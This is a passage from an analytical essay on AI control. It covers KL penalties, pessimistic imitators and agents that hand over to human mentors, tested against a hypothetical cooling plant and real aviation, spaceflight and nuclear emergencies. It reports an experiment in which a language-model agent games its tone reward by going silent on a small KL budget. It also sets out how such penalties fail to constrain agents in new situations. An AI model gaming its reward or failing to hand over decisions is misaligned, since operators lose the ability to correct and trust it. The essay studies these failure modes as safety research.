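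*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training has trouble moving a model far from its past behavior. The model learns from its own attempts, so if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. The model can therefore stay close to its past behavior even if nobody has set a limit.

Some of the evidence against a fixed limit concerns the measure, pass@k. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k gives credit for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. When the paper also required correct reasoning, it found that training helped at every k. But lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole pattern. Yue, Chen and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems and found at least one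 sound solution for 24 of them.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that standard training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but that more problems were lost than gained. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Their alternative method concentrates on problems the model has not yet solved and makes its failed attempts less likely. On a 30-problem competition, the base model solved 53.3 percent of problems within 256 tries, compared with 63.3 percent after training with the new method and 46.7 percent after training with a standard one. The new method's gain over the base model was only three problems, and the two roughly tied on three larger benchmarks.

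The clearest counterexample is *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), in which Sun, Cao and colleagues invented a puzzle language that no model could have seen before. On one family of puzzles, their starting model solved nothing in 128 tries. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, so they first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles. Then its success rate suddenly rose, eventually reaching 100 percent. The model still did poorly on problems that needed an unconventional solution. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports accuracy near zero after training in most tests that required a new strategy.

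Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The models first learned arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Further training never improved success within 128 tries on problems in that range, but training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved success on harder problems by up to 42 percent. The gains depended on training problems that were difficult but not too difficult for the model. Skills also carried over to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, if at least 1 percent of the original data came from that setting, but not if the share was 0.1 percent or less.

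Combining known skills seems promising. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training a model on pairs of joined problems raised its accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 percent. If this holds for emergencies, training may do more to help an agent combine familiar actions in new ways than to help it find a new kind of action.

A large change in behavior may require few departures from the base model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model answer 120 competition problems, but inserted the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed. This changed about 4 percent of tokens and raised first-try accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2 percent. Within 256 tries, the base model with inserted tokens also solved more problems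 than the trained model (67.5 against 61.4 percent). The average distance per token can therefore be small even when a few choices redirect the rest of an answer.

### A penalty that constrains little in new situations

The reference policy in a KL penalty is usually a learned imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping an agent close to the imitation doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the people. Suppose the plant's operators would never open a certain valve, but an imitator trained on their log assigns a one-in-a-million probability to opening it. An agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but its divergence from the operators is infinite because it sometimes opens a valve they never would.

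The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators choose and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. For each hypothesis that fits the record, another agrees with it in every recorded situation but predicts different behavior in some new kind of situation. The record supports both equally, so the second gets less weight only because it is more complex. If describing the difference takes Δ extra bits, the second hypothesis has at least about 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

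An imitator that reasons well must therefore keep giving some probability to unusual behavior in new situations, so an agent can depart from human behavior there with little KL divergence. If Δ is 20, the unusual behavior keeps a weight of about one in a million, and switching to it adds at most about 13.9 to the total KL divergence, however long the agent continues. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a new kind of event occurs, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible score with a KL divergence that depends mainly on how simply the goal and the event can be described. The demonstrators' caution does not affect this bound. More data affects it only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and their number falls extremely slowly.

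This helps someone who wants the hall flooded during a double pump failure if the score is accurate, but if the score is flawed, the highest-scoring policy may be harmful and the penalty will do little to prevent it. Limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves from some actions to others, would be worse. A limit of 0.05 would let an agent take an action nearly 5 percent of the time even if people never take it and the imitation is perfect, whereas any finite KL limit would keep that probability at zero.

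No computer can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for a conversation of 256 tokens. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The first few silences used much of the budget. After those, the imitator predicted more silence, so staying silent added little KL divergence.

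A budget of 10 allows behavior with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the imitator. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond to a student's remarks with silence. In 89 percent of comparisons, another language model rated the original model's transcript above that of the agent with a budget of 20. The experiment shows that an agent can use a fairly small budget to settle into behavior that its designers didn't want. It didn't test the part of the theoretical argument that says policies earning nearly the highest reward are generally simple.

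### Too tight for one flooding and too loose for another

A KL penalty at the plant could cause both kinds of mistake. Suppose the imitator uses only the hall's temperature, while the controller predicts losses from all the instruments. To avoid probabilities of zero, the imitator adds one to the count of each action. At an ordinary alarm temperature, it therefore gives flooding a probability of 1 in 10,003. At a temperature not in the log, it has no other counts to use, so it gives each of the three actions a probability of one third. Let β be 2,000 on the plant's scale of losses.

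On the night of the double failure, the temperature at first looks the same as in any other alarm. The controller correctly predicts that flooding will lose 100 and that the other responses will lose 10,000. The advantage of 9,900 multiplies the weight of flooding by e^4.95, or about 141, but this raises its probability only to 1.4 percent. On another day, a broken thermometer reads 400 degrees, and the controller wrongly predicts the same losses. The multiplier is again 141, but the probability of flooding starts at one third, so it rises to 98.6 percent.

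The same limit is therefore too tight for a good new action and too loose for a bad one. Adjusting β can't fix this, because at every setting the agent is still more likely to flood in the false alarm than in the emergency. The size of the penalty depends on how closely the situation resembles the imitator's training data, and here the emergency resembles that data more than the false alarm does.

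Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. Suppose three hypotheses about the operators are still plausible, and they assign flooding probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0. The pessimistic imitator then gives flooding a probability of 0, so an agent with any finite KL limit can't flood the hall on its own. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a limit based on this imitator is at least as strict as one based on the operators themselves.

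Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that it needs people on hand and that this kind of KL limit could hold back a superhuman agent, although they expect the limit to allow performance above the human level. At the plant, the limit would prevent the mistaken flooding if at least one plausible hypothesis ruled out flooding at 400 degrees. It would also block the correct flooding if a plausible hypothesis ruled that out, and the hall would then survive only if an operator answered the call and thought of the flood valves in time.

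## A proof that a pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier designed an agent that is cautious about how the world works, rather than about what people would do, as the pessimistic imitator is. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic version of this agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. They wanted to prevent disasters that designers cannot describe in advance, so the proof doesn't depend on any definition of harm. It therefore also applies to beneficial events, such as a first rescue.

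### How the agent decides

The agent starts with a huge collection of world-models. Each is a program that predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far, and each has a starting probability, or prior weight, which the agent updates by Bayes' theorem. At every step the agent ranks the models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total. It then follows the pessimistic rule given earlier and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the kept models. A policy's value here is its average future reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher β keeps more models, which can lower a policy's worst-case value but never raise it.

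Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, in proportion to their weights, and uses them to calculate the value X of letting the mentor act. Let Y be the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy. The agent defers to the mentor whenever Y is 0. Otherwise, it defers only if X exceeds Y plus a random positive number, which Cohen and Hutter suggest drawing uniformly from the range 0 to 2. Since X can exceed Y by at most 1, this happens at most half the time, however much better the mentor looks.

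Nobody could run this agent with a realistic collection of models. Offline reinforcement learning uses penalties and restrictions that are similar in approach and practical to run, but they lack the agent's guarantee.

### The theorem and why it holds

Let E be an event that a program can recognize from the history and the latest action, within the limits on time and memory that apply to the world-models. "The flood valves open" is an example. Cohen and Hutter's "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem concerns the probability that, over its whole lifetime, the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time. This probability is at least

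1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here μ is the true world-model and w(μ) is its prior weight. The constant c_E is w(μ_E)/w(μ), where μ_E is an altered copy of μ that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The denominator above is therefore w(μ_E), the prior weight of the altered copy.

Suppose E is the first flooding of the cooling plant's hall. Until someone floods the hall, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so the ratio between their weights stays at c_E. The chance that the weight of the true model μ ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. The altered copy μ_E will therefore probably always have a weight above 1 − β, which guarantees that it is among the kept models. While it is there, flooding has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action with a positive worst-case value, or hands over to the mentor if there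 is none.

Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, so the altered copy starts at 0.00001.

| β | 1 − β | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | None (the formula gives −999) |
| 0.99999 | 0.00001 | None (the formula gives 0) |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 90% |
| 0.9999999 | 0.0000001 | 99% |

The theorem guarantees nothing here about an agent that is 99 percent pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of mentor-led actions before the agent takes over could raise the weight of the true model. If it rose to 0.9, a β of 0.999991 would be enough for the 99 percent guarantee. But the ratio c_E would still be 0.001, so more data of the same kind can't lower the required β below about 0.999.

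### A first rescue is also unprecedented

The proof applies whether or not E is bad. E could be "an action that saves a hall after both pumps have failed", if a program can recognize such an action. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to save a hall in this way. This is premise 1 in its strongest form, because the agent treats a new event as worthless even if nearly all of its models predict that the event would help.

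The four-premise argument leaves out a limit on how many events the guarantee covers. The weights of all the models add up to 1, so fewer than 1/(1 − β) events can have an altered copy with a prior weight above 1 − β. At β = 0.999999, the guarantee covers fewer than a million events, and under a prior that favors short programs these are mostly events with short descriptions. The agent may fail to avoid more complicated new events, good or bad. A single command to open the flood valves is easy to describe, so it is the kind of action the agent would refuse.

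Cohen and Hutter describe the same effect in terms of the agent's incentives in a corollary they call "Change is useless". They define an event as possibly useful to an agent if some plan leads through the event and still has a positive value afterward. With at least the probability given by the theorem, no plan that leads through an unprecedented E has a positive worst-case value. They mean the corollary to reassure people who worry that an advanced agent would find it useful to take control of the computer that issues its rewards. At the plant, it means that the agent does not find flooding useful for saving the hall.

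Rejecting some new but correct actions is easiest to justify where a mistake would be final. Cohen, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as michaelcohen (2020) under the paper's title, gives the example of the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead." Designers would need only an upper limit on how hard this event is to compute, not a formal definition of it. No list of forbidden actions offers comparable protection, and few rescues would justify giving it up.

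### Matching the mentor and doing better

Cohen and Hutter also prove that pessimism doesn't ruin the agent's performance. With probability 1, the value of its policy eventually trails that of the mentor's policy by at most an arbitrarily small amount, and the probability of a handover falls to zero. But the result gives no time limit and allows any finite number of failures first, so an agent could lose the hall in the plant's only double pump failure without contradicting it.

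*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a successor to the pessimistic agent with a known rate of learning. Over T steps, the expected number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), or slightly faster. Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 steps in a million. The share shrinks as T grows, but those steps could still include a disaster.

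The agent can also do better than its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β. The agent improves on the mentor by more often choosing an action the mentor already takes, rather than by finding a new one.

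For more realistic cases, they argue only informally that people often miss patterns a careful reasoner would be 99 percent sure of, and that a 99 percent pessimistic agent could exploit them. That may well be true, but in the example above an agent with a β of 0.99 had no safety guarantee. In the forum post, michaelcohen concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than people, and that its usefulness at that level is unclear. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, worried in a comment on the post that such an agent might always defer to the mentor and so be useless.

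### The agent on the night of the double failure

Suppose that, on the agent's scale from 0 to 1, the future is worth 0.99 after a flood and 0.01 after a fire. The true model now has a weight of 0.9. A model in which rewards end with the first flood has a weight of 0.0009. A model in which rewards end with the first double pump failure has a weight of 0.000009, because that event takes longer to describe. Suppose also that the agent drops each of the last two models whenever its weight is below 1 − β, and that the other models it keeps predict the outcomes correctly.

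| β | Altered models kept | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Neither | Floods the hall |
| 0.9995 | First flooding | Reduces load, and the hall burns |
| 0.999995 | Both | Hands over to an operator |

The agent is most dangerous here at the middle setting. Flooding has a worst-case value of 0 and reducing load has a worst-case value of 0.01, so the agent prefers to reduce load even though it fully expects a fire. Because 0.01 is more than 0, the second test doesn't trigger a handover. At the highest setting, the failure itself is unprecedented, so every action has a worst-case value of 0 and the decision goes to an operator.

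The first test could still save the hall at the middle setting. If the agent is sure that an operator would flood the hall, X is 0.99 and the chance of a handover is 49 percent per step. With one step a minute, the agent would hand over within five minutes about 97 percent of the time. But the agent learns what operators would do from a record in which they have only ever reduced load or switched pumps, so it has little reason to expect one to flood the hall. If it puts that chance at 1 percent, the chance of a handover within five minutes is only about 2 percent.

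If an operator floods the hall and rewards continue, the observation rules out the model in which flooding ends them. The agent can then consider flooding in a later emergency, even if the only precedent was a drill.

### A handover triggered by novelty

Ebtekar and Cohen's successor handles the small positive value differently. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a reward of −L possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a change and much to lose. It maximizes the average over all its models and hands over whenever its best policy has a value of −1 or less. If the chance that rewards will be −L forever is p, no policy has a value above 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a 0.2 percent chance is therefore enough to make the agent hand over, even if a familiar action would otherwise earn a little.

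The optimizing part of the agent never causes E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C). Here K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, and C is a constant. Each extra bit in K(E) doubles the threshold for L. Unlike the 2020 bound, this threshold doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment.

However, an ordinary loss can't trigger this handover, because even a burned hall is worth 0.01, far above −1. Suppose the agent sees nothing new in the double failure, perhaps because its instruments show only an overheating alarm, but has other evidence that the hall will burn. It assigns a 0.1 percent chance that a first flooding would lead to −999 forever. Flooding is then worth 0.999 × 0.99 − 0.001 × 999, or about −0.01, so the agent lets the hall burn and calls nobody, unless one of its random exploratory handovers falls on that night. After a million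 steps, the chance of starting one is 1 percent per step.

Ebtekar and Cohen say that their agent doesn't distinguish good new events from bad ones, so some harmless actions are unavailable to it. They suggest that more powerful or adventurous mentors may help, if formal verification can show that those mentors are safe.

### Slow, absent or baffled mentors

All these results assume that a mentor chooses an action as soon as the agent hands over control. If the hall will burn in ten minutes and the operator needs fifteen to reach the controls, the agent has no procedure for the time before the operator arrives. A late handover can also leave the mentor with fewer options. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the consequences of other policies' earlier actions, and that researchers still have to study whether mentors can stay safe under those conditions.

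In routine work, handovers can quickly become rare. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, simulated a pessimistic imitator that recommended restaurants for three fussy clients. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked a human expert for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit. But the expert's way of serving each client never changed, so after enough examples the imitator had little left to ask. The real world is less predictable, and Cohen and colleagues observe that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

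A capable mentor doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, any algorithm either needs excessive supervision or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided it. The paper's algorithm asks for help less and less often, but it must be given a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that class can't be too complex. It also assumes that what is learned in one situation applies in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) makes the same kind of assumption about an agent that follows a standard algorithm in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. A double pump failure may not be similar enough to anything the operators have already handled.

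The theorems also don't help if the mentor doesn't know what to do. They compare the agent's performance with the mentor's, so an agent that lets the hall burn meets the standard if the operators would have done the same. Operators could often not know what to do, judging by the NASA review in which flight crews rarely did well without a checklist. In those cases, a handover helps only if someone on duty can work out the new response in time to save the hall.

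## Emergencies in which the right action had no precedent

People on duty have sometimes worked out a new response to an emergency in time. These cases test premise 2, that in some new emergencies the correct action lies outside the record of past behavior. Accident investigators reconstruct what a crew did and which procedures applied, and it is often possible to find out whether anyone had done the same thing before.

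### Fourteen airline rescues

Sarter and colleagues examined 14 accidents and listed the rules that crews adapted to the circumstances and the solutions they invented on the spot because no rule applied. According to these lists, crews adapted a rule in 12 of the accidents, invented a solution in 12, and did both in 10.

The second figure overstates how often crews did something new, because Sarter and colleagues classify an action by how the crew arrived at it. The solutions they count as invented include hand signals in a cockpit too noisy for speech, photographs of a broken engine, and a decision to abandon a landing and go around, a maneuver every airline pilot practices. In perhaps half of the 14 accidents, the crew used the aircraft's controls in a way that neither procedures nor ordinary practice covered.

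These cases can't show how often the right action has no precedent, because Sarter and colleagues chose them for their good outcomes. They took the cases mainly from a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) database of lessons learned and from a pilots' union's airmanship awards. They also left the crews' mistakes out of the analysis. On Aloha Airlines flight 243, for example, the pilots descended at 280 to 290 knots after part of the cabin roof tore off, although the checklist advised flying as slowly as possible if the structure might be damaged.

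### Steering with the engines

On July 19, 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232 broke apart at 37,000 feet. The damage disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the DC-10's control surfaces. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) explains that the manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had all considered such a failure too unlikely to need a procedure. The closest exercise in the crew's training was the loss of two of the three systems.

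The aircraft began a descending turn to the right and did not respond to the controls. The captain, Alfred Haynes, reduced power on the left engine, and the wings leveled. From then on, the crew controlled the aircraft with the throttles of the two wing engines. Uneven power turned it, and changing the power on both sides had some effect on its climb or descent. The crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but the right wing dropped just before touchdown and the aircraft broke up. Of the 296 people aboard, 112 died, including a passenger who died a month later.

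In 1985, the pilots of a Boeing 747 that had lost all four hydraulic systems over Japan also tried to control it with engine power, but it crashed, killing more than 500 people. Denny Fitch, a United training pilot, was a passenger on flight 232. According to Sarter and colleagues, he had wondered after the Japanese crash whether anyone could fly an airliner by throttle alone, and had practiced it in a simulator. He offered to help and operated the throttles for the last half hour. The failure was also more likely than the experts had assumed. The NTSB lists two earlier wide-body flights that lost three of their four hydraulic systems and landed safely on the fourth. In one of them, in 1981, the fan had come off a tail engine, much as on flight 232.

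In 1989, a log of United's own flights would probably have contained no example of steering by thrust. A worldwide log would have contained at least one, but that is too few for most definitions of support, and an algorithm that learned from outcomes would have counted the crash as evidence against the technique.

Steering by thrust was still the right choice at the time, because the normal controls did nothing. The NTSB had other DC-10 pilots attempt the same flight in a simulator. They could control the speed, direction, rate of descent or touchdown point separately, but controlling all of them at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB concluded that training would not help and that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

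Simulated flights can also leave gaps in a record. In a talk that Bourgeois-Bougrine quotes, Haynes recalled that the first step of the engine-failure checklist was to close the throttle, but the throttle would not move, though it always had in the simulator.

### A levee, a landing program and a flap setting

The sideslip on TACA flight 110 came at the end of a longer improvisation. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Incident* (1991), both engines of the Boeing 737 stopped in heavy rain and hail at about 16,500 feet on May 24, 1988. The pilots relit them with the starters, but neither engine reached idle speed, and advancing the throttles overheated them, so the crew shut them down. The brief does not mention the sideslip, but Sarter and colleagues, who also used interviews and documentaries, describe the approach. The pilots ruled out a highway because of traffic and headed for a canal.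 At about 1,500 feet, the first officer noticed a grass levee beside the canal. To lose speed and line up with the levee, the crew banked one way while steering the other, which moved the aircraft partly sideways and increased its drag. Everyone on board survived the landing.

In July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel, and its captain, who also flew gliders, used a sideslip to land it on a former air base at Gimli, Manitoba. Sarter and colleagues call this maneuver "unheard of at the time" in a large airliner, but pilots of gliders and light aircraft sideslip routinely, and airline pilots use a mild version when landing in a crosswind. An envelope learned only from airline flights would probably have blocked a steep sideslip, while one learned from all kinds of flying might have allowed it.

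On Qantas flight 32, software nearly ruled out a landing that was possible. An engine on the Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after takeoff from Singapore on November 4, 2010, damaging the wing, fuel system, brakes and flight controls. The five pilots on the flight deck spent about 50 minutes working through checklists for more than 50 faults, using their own judgment about which steps to follow. For instance, they stopped transferring fuel between the wings because one pilot had seen fuel leaking from the wing.

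The crew then used a program to calculate the landing distance, but it could not produce an answer. The aircraft was 50 tons over its maximum landing weight, and the calculation assumed a wet runway, which the crew knew to be dry. When they changed that input, the program showed that the aircraft could stop with about 100 meters to spare. The aircraft stopped 150 meters from the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt. The crew had corrected a false, pessimistic assumption without overriding the limit. Likewise, when a learned envelope rejects every available action, better information about the situation may help more than looser limits.

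On Southwest Airlines flight 1380, on April 17, 2018, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737. Debris broke a window, and one passenger died. The checklist for landing with one engine called for flaps at 15 degrees, but the captain was worried about controlling the damaged aircraft and chose 5. The airline's handbook gave no approach speed for that combination, so she took the 160 knots recommended for flaps 15 and added 20. (In their summary, Sarter and colleagues credit this decision to Air Transat flight 236, but their detailed account places it on the Southwest flight. The Air Transat aircraft landed with no engines and no flaps.)

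The flap setting differed from the checklist's, but it was not new. Pilots routinely use 5 degrees of flap in other phases of flight, and the captain of Aloha flight 243 had landed a damaged 737 with that setting 30 years earlier, after finding that more flap made it harder to control. Sarter and colleagues also count the Southwest captain's slow descent as an adapted rule, although a note in the descent checklist advised limiting speed if the structure might be damaged. An envelope learned only from the checklist's main steps would therefore have been stricter than the full checklist.

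### Apollo 13 and the Mann Gulch escape fire

An oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in April 1970, while the spacecraft was on its way to the moon. The command module was losing its power and oxygen, so the three astronauts moved into the lunar module for most of the 87 hours until splashdown. The lunar module was built to support two people for about two days. Wu, Parisi and colleagues report in *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations* that NASA engineers had written a plan for using it as a lifeboat several years earlier, but the plan covered a much shorter period and had to be extensively reworked. The return also required firing the lunar module's engine while the two craft were docked, which the crew of Apollo 9 had done the year before.

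On Apollo 13, there was no ready solution when carbon dioxide built up in the lunar module, because the command module's spare filter canisters were square and did not fit the round openings. Engineers in Houston made an adapter out of plastic bags, cardboard, tape and a spacesuit hose, tested it, and radioed instructions to the crew. Like the fire engine's hose at the cooling plant, the adapter was a new kind of action, and no setting of an envelope could have produced it.

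In August 1949, a wildfire in Mann Gulch, Montana, was about to overtake 16 firefighters on a grassy slope. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire ahead of him and lay down in its ashes, where the main fire had nothing left to burn. He called the others to join him, but none did. Two escaped over the ridge and 13 died. Bourgeois-Bougrine treats the escape fire as an example of individual insight, in contrast to the teamwork on Apollo 13 and United 232.

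Dodge had not been taught to light an escape fire, but the technique was not new. People on the Great Plains had long used it to survive grass fires, and James Fenimore Cooper described it in his 1827 novel *The Prairie*. The firefighters' training did not cover it, which may be partly why the others did not follow Dodge. Lighting a fire and lying down in front of a wildfire looks like suicide to someone who has never heard of the technique, and a filter based on the crew's past behavior would also have rejected it.

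### The trained response at Three Mile Island

A trained response helped cause the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. Meanwhile, the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. The operators had been trained never to let this tank fill completely, because pressure then becomes hard to control. So within about five minutes they had shut off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from another. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, and about half the core melted.

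The operators had misread the gauge, as they told investigators in testimony Rasmussen later used. The water level in the pressurizer was rising even though the reactor as a whole was losing water. The right action was to leave the pumps running while the pressurizer filled, which contradicted their training. An envelope based on that training would probably have blocked the right action and allowed the operators to cut the water.

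Including other plants' records could have made things worse. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at only 9 percent power. They found the leak after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. An algorithm that treated every safe outcome as a good demonstration would have learned from Davis-Besse to cut the water. An engineer at the manufacturer worked out what would have happened at higher power and so drew the opposite lesson. He recommended new instructions for operators, but Three Mile Island had not received them by the time of the accident.

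A standard procedure also did harm on Air Transat flight 236 in 2001. Fuel was leaking from a line to the right engine. When a warning showed that the tanks were out of balance, the crew moved fuel from the left wing to the right, where it leaked away. Both engines eventually stopped, and the crew glided about 75 miles to the Azores. Sarter and colleagues include the flight because the pilots handled the glide and landing so well.

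### What earlier records would have blocked

The table classifies each response by the four kinds of novelty and gives the likely verdict of an envelope learned from earlier records.

| Response | What was new | Would the envelope have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| United 232: steering by thrust | Situation and combination | Yes if the record stores throttle settings in pairs, no if it stores each throttle separately |
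| TACA 110: steep sideslip | Situation, and the action for most airline records | Yes, unless the record includes other kinds of flying |
| Qantas 32: landing 50 tons overweight | Situation | Probably, if it limits landing weight to past values |
| Southwest 1380: flaps 5 with one engine | Combination | Yes if the record links flap settings to engine failures, no if it stores them alone |
| Apollo 13: lunar module as a lifeboat | Situation and combination | Not system by system, but limits on running time would have |
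| Apollo 13: filter adapter | Kind of action | It would have had no command to check |
| Mann Gulch: escape fire | Combination | It might have allowed the fire, which crews also light to burn off fuel, but not lying down in front of another |
| Three Mile Island: letting the pressurizer fill | Situation | Probably |

Premise 2 is therefore true of real emergencies if the record stores whole responses to particular situations, because every response in the table, taken as a whole, was absent from the records that the people involved would normally have used. The premise is true much less often if the record stores single actions, since most of these responses combined familiar actions in new ways. Only the sideslip clearly required a control movement that ordinary airline records lacked, and that movement was very common in glider pilots' records.

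An envelope that checked each throttle separately would have let the United crew steer, but it would also let a confused crew roll a healthy airliner onto its side.

In several of these emergencies, one person knew something that the official record lacked. Fitch had practiced in a simulator. When ice destroyed both engines of Scandinavian Airlines flight 751 in 1991, an off-duty captain helped the crew. The airline's emergency checklist had no flap settings or speeds for landing without engines, but he had written his own, based on a different aircraft. On Apollo 12, lightning struck the rocket shortly after launch and scrambled the data reaching mission control. One flight controller recognized the pattern of numbers from an earlier test, and the crew restored the readings by switching one unit to its backup power supply. These responses were unprecedented to most of the people involved.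 An envelope learned from a typical operator's behavior would probably not reflect such knowledge, since very few people have it and they seldom need to use it.

### Time for trial and error

Many of the new responses began as small experiments that the crew could reverse. The United crew had 44 minutes between the engine failure and touchdown, and the aircraft pitched up and down about once a minute, so they had around 40 cycles to learn what the throttles did. In Haynes's account, much of the conversation amounted to "let us try this". But his first reduction in power, which stopped the aircraft from rolling over, had to work immediately. At the end the crew again had no time to experiment, because a change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect.

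The crew of Air France flight 066 had an easier problem after an engine on their Airbus A380 lost its fan in 2017. The flight computer calculated an altitude at which the other three engines should have held a constant speed, but it left out the drag from the damaged engine. The aircraft kept slowing at that altitude, so the captain descended in steps. The speed held at 29,000 feet, more than 5,000 feet below the calculated altitude, and he went down another 2,000 feet to reduce the strain on the engines. Each step was a small departure from the computer's recommendation, and the crew could check the result before taking the next.

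Other responses allowed only one attempt. The TACA crew could try several times to restart the engines, but they could land only once and had perhaps a minute after spotting the levee. On British Airways flight 38 in 2008, both engines lost power less than a minute before touchdown at Heathrow. The captain partly retracted the flaps to reduce drag, and the aircraft cleared an antenna before hitting the ground short of the runway. Dodge probably had about a minute to light his fire and get into the ashes. In cases like these, a system needs a reliable prediction before it acts.

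Simulation can predict whether an unprecedented action will work, if there is time to run it. About four hours before the planned descent of Apollo 14's lunar module, ground staff noticed that a faulty switch was sending an abort signal to its computer. Programmers wrote a procedure to make the computer ignore the signal. Their first versions crashed the simulated lunar module several times. They corrected the procedure, tested it again and sent it up, and the crew landed safely. A safety envelope should normally block any attempt to disable an abort command. It was justified here because the team had a model good enough to expose their mistakes before the astronauts relied on the procedure.

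Having time for trial and error helps only if people can tell whether an attempt is working. The Three Mile Island operators had more than two hours, which was plenty, but they misread a rising gauge as confirmation that they had been right to cut the water.

### How often nobody has a prepared answer

NASA's records come closer to giving a rate than collections of rescues do, because they include anomalies ranging from trivial to life-threatening. Wu and colleagues count 362 anomalies across the 11 crewed Apollo missions, and 35 of them (about 10 percent) were significant enough to need urgent expert diagnosis. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues report that these 35 affected 10 of the 11 missions, in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*.

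The rate of anomalies on the International Space Station depends on how they are defined. Wu and colleagues count 67 high-priority anomalies from 2000 to 2018, about 3.5 a year, and 33 significant ones from 2002 to 2019, about 1.8 a year. Buckland and colleagues put the average at 1.7 a year, with 3 to 4 a year early on. More than 65 percent of the 67 high-priority anomalies occurred by 2006. As a machine ages, its engineers fix early defects and its operators build up a record, so a learned envelope would have the least data behind it in the years when urgent surprises are most common.

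These numbers don't measure how often the right action was new, because an anomaly that affected power or life support could count as significant even if a procedure for it existed. Wu and colleagues say that engineers prepare responses in advance for the vast majority of spaceflight anomalies. They also warn that a prepared response may be wrong if the cause differs from the one its designers had in mind, as happened with the fuel on Air Transat 236.

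A familiar repair can sometimes fix a failure that no one has prepared a diagnosis for. In 2013 one of the space station's two cooling loops shut down, putting half the systems aboard in danger of overheating. Ground staff tried several workarounds, including moving a valve beyond its normal limits, but none worked. The crew fixed the problem by replacing the pump module on a spacewalk, using established procedures.

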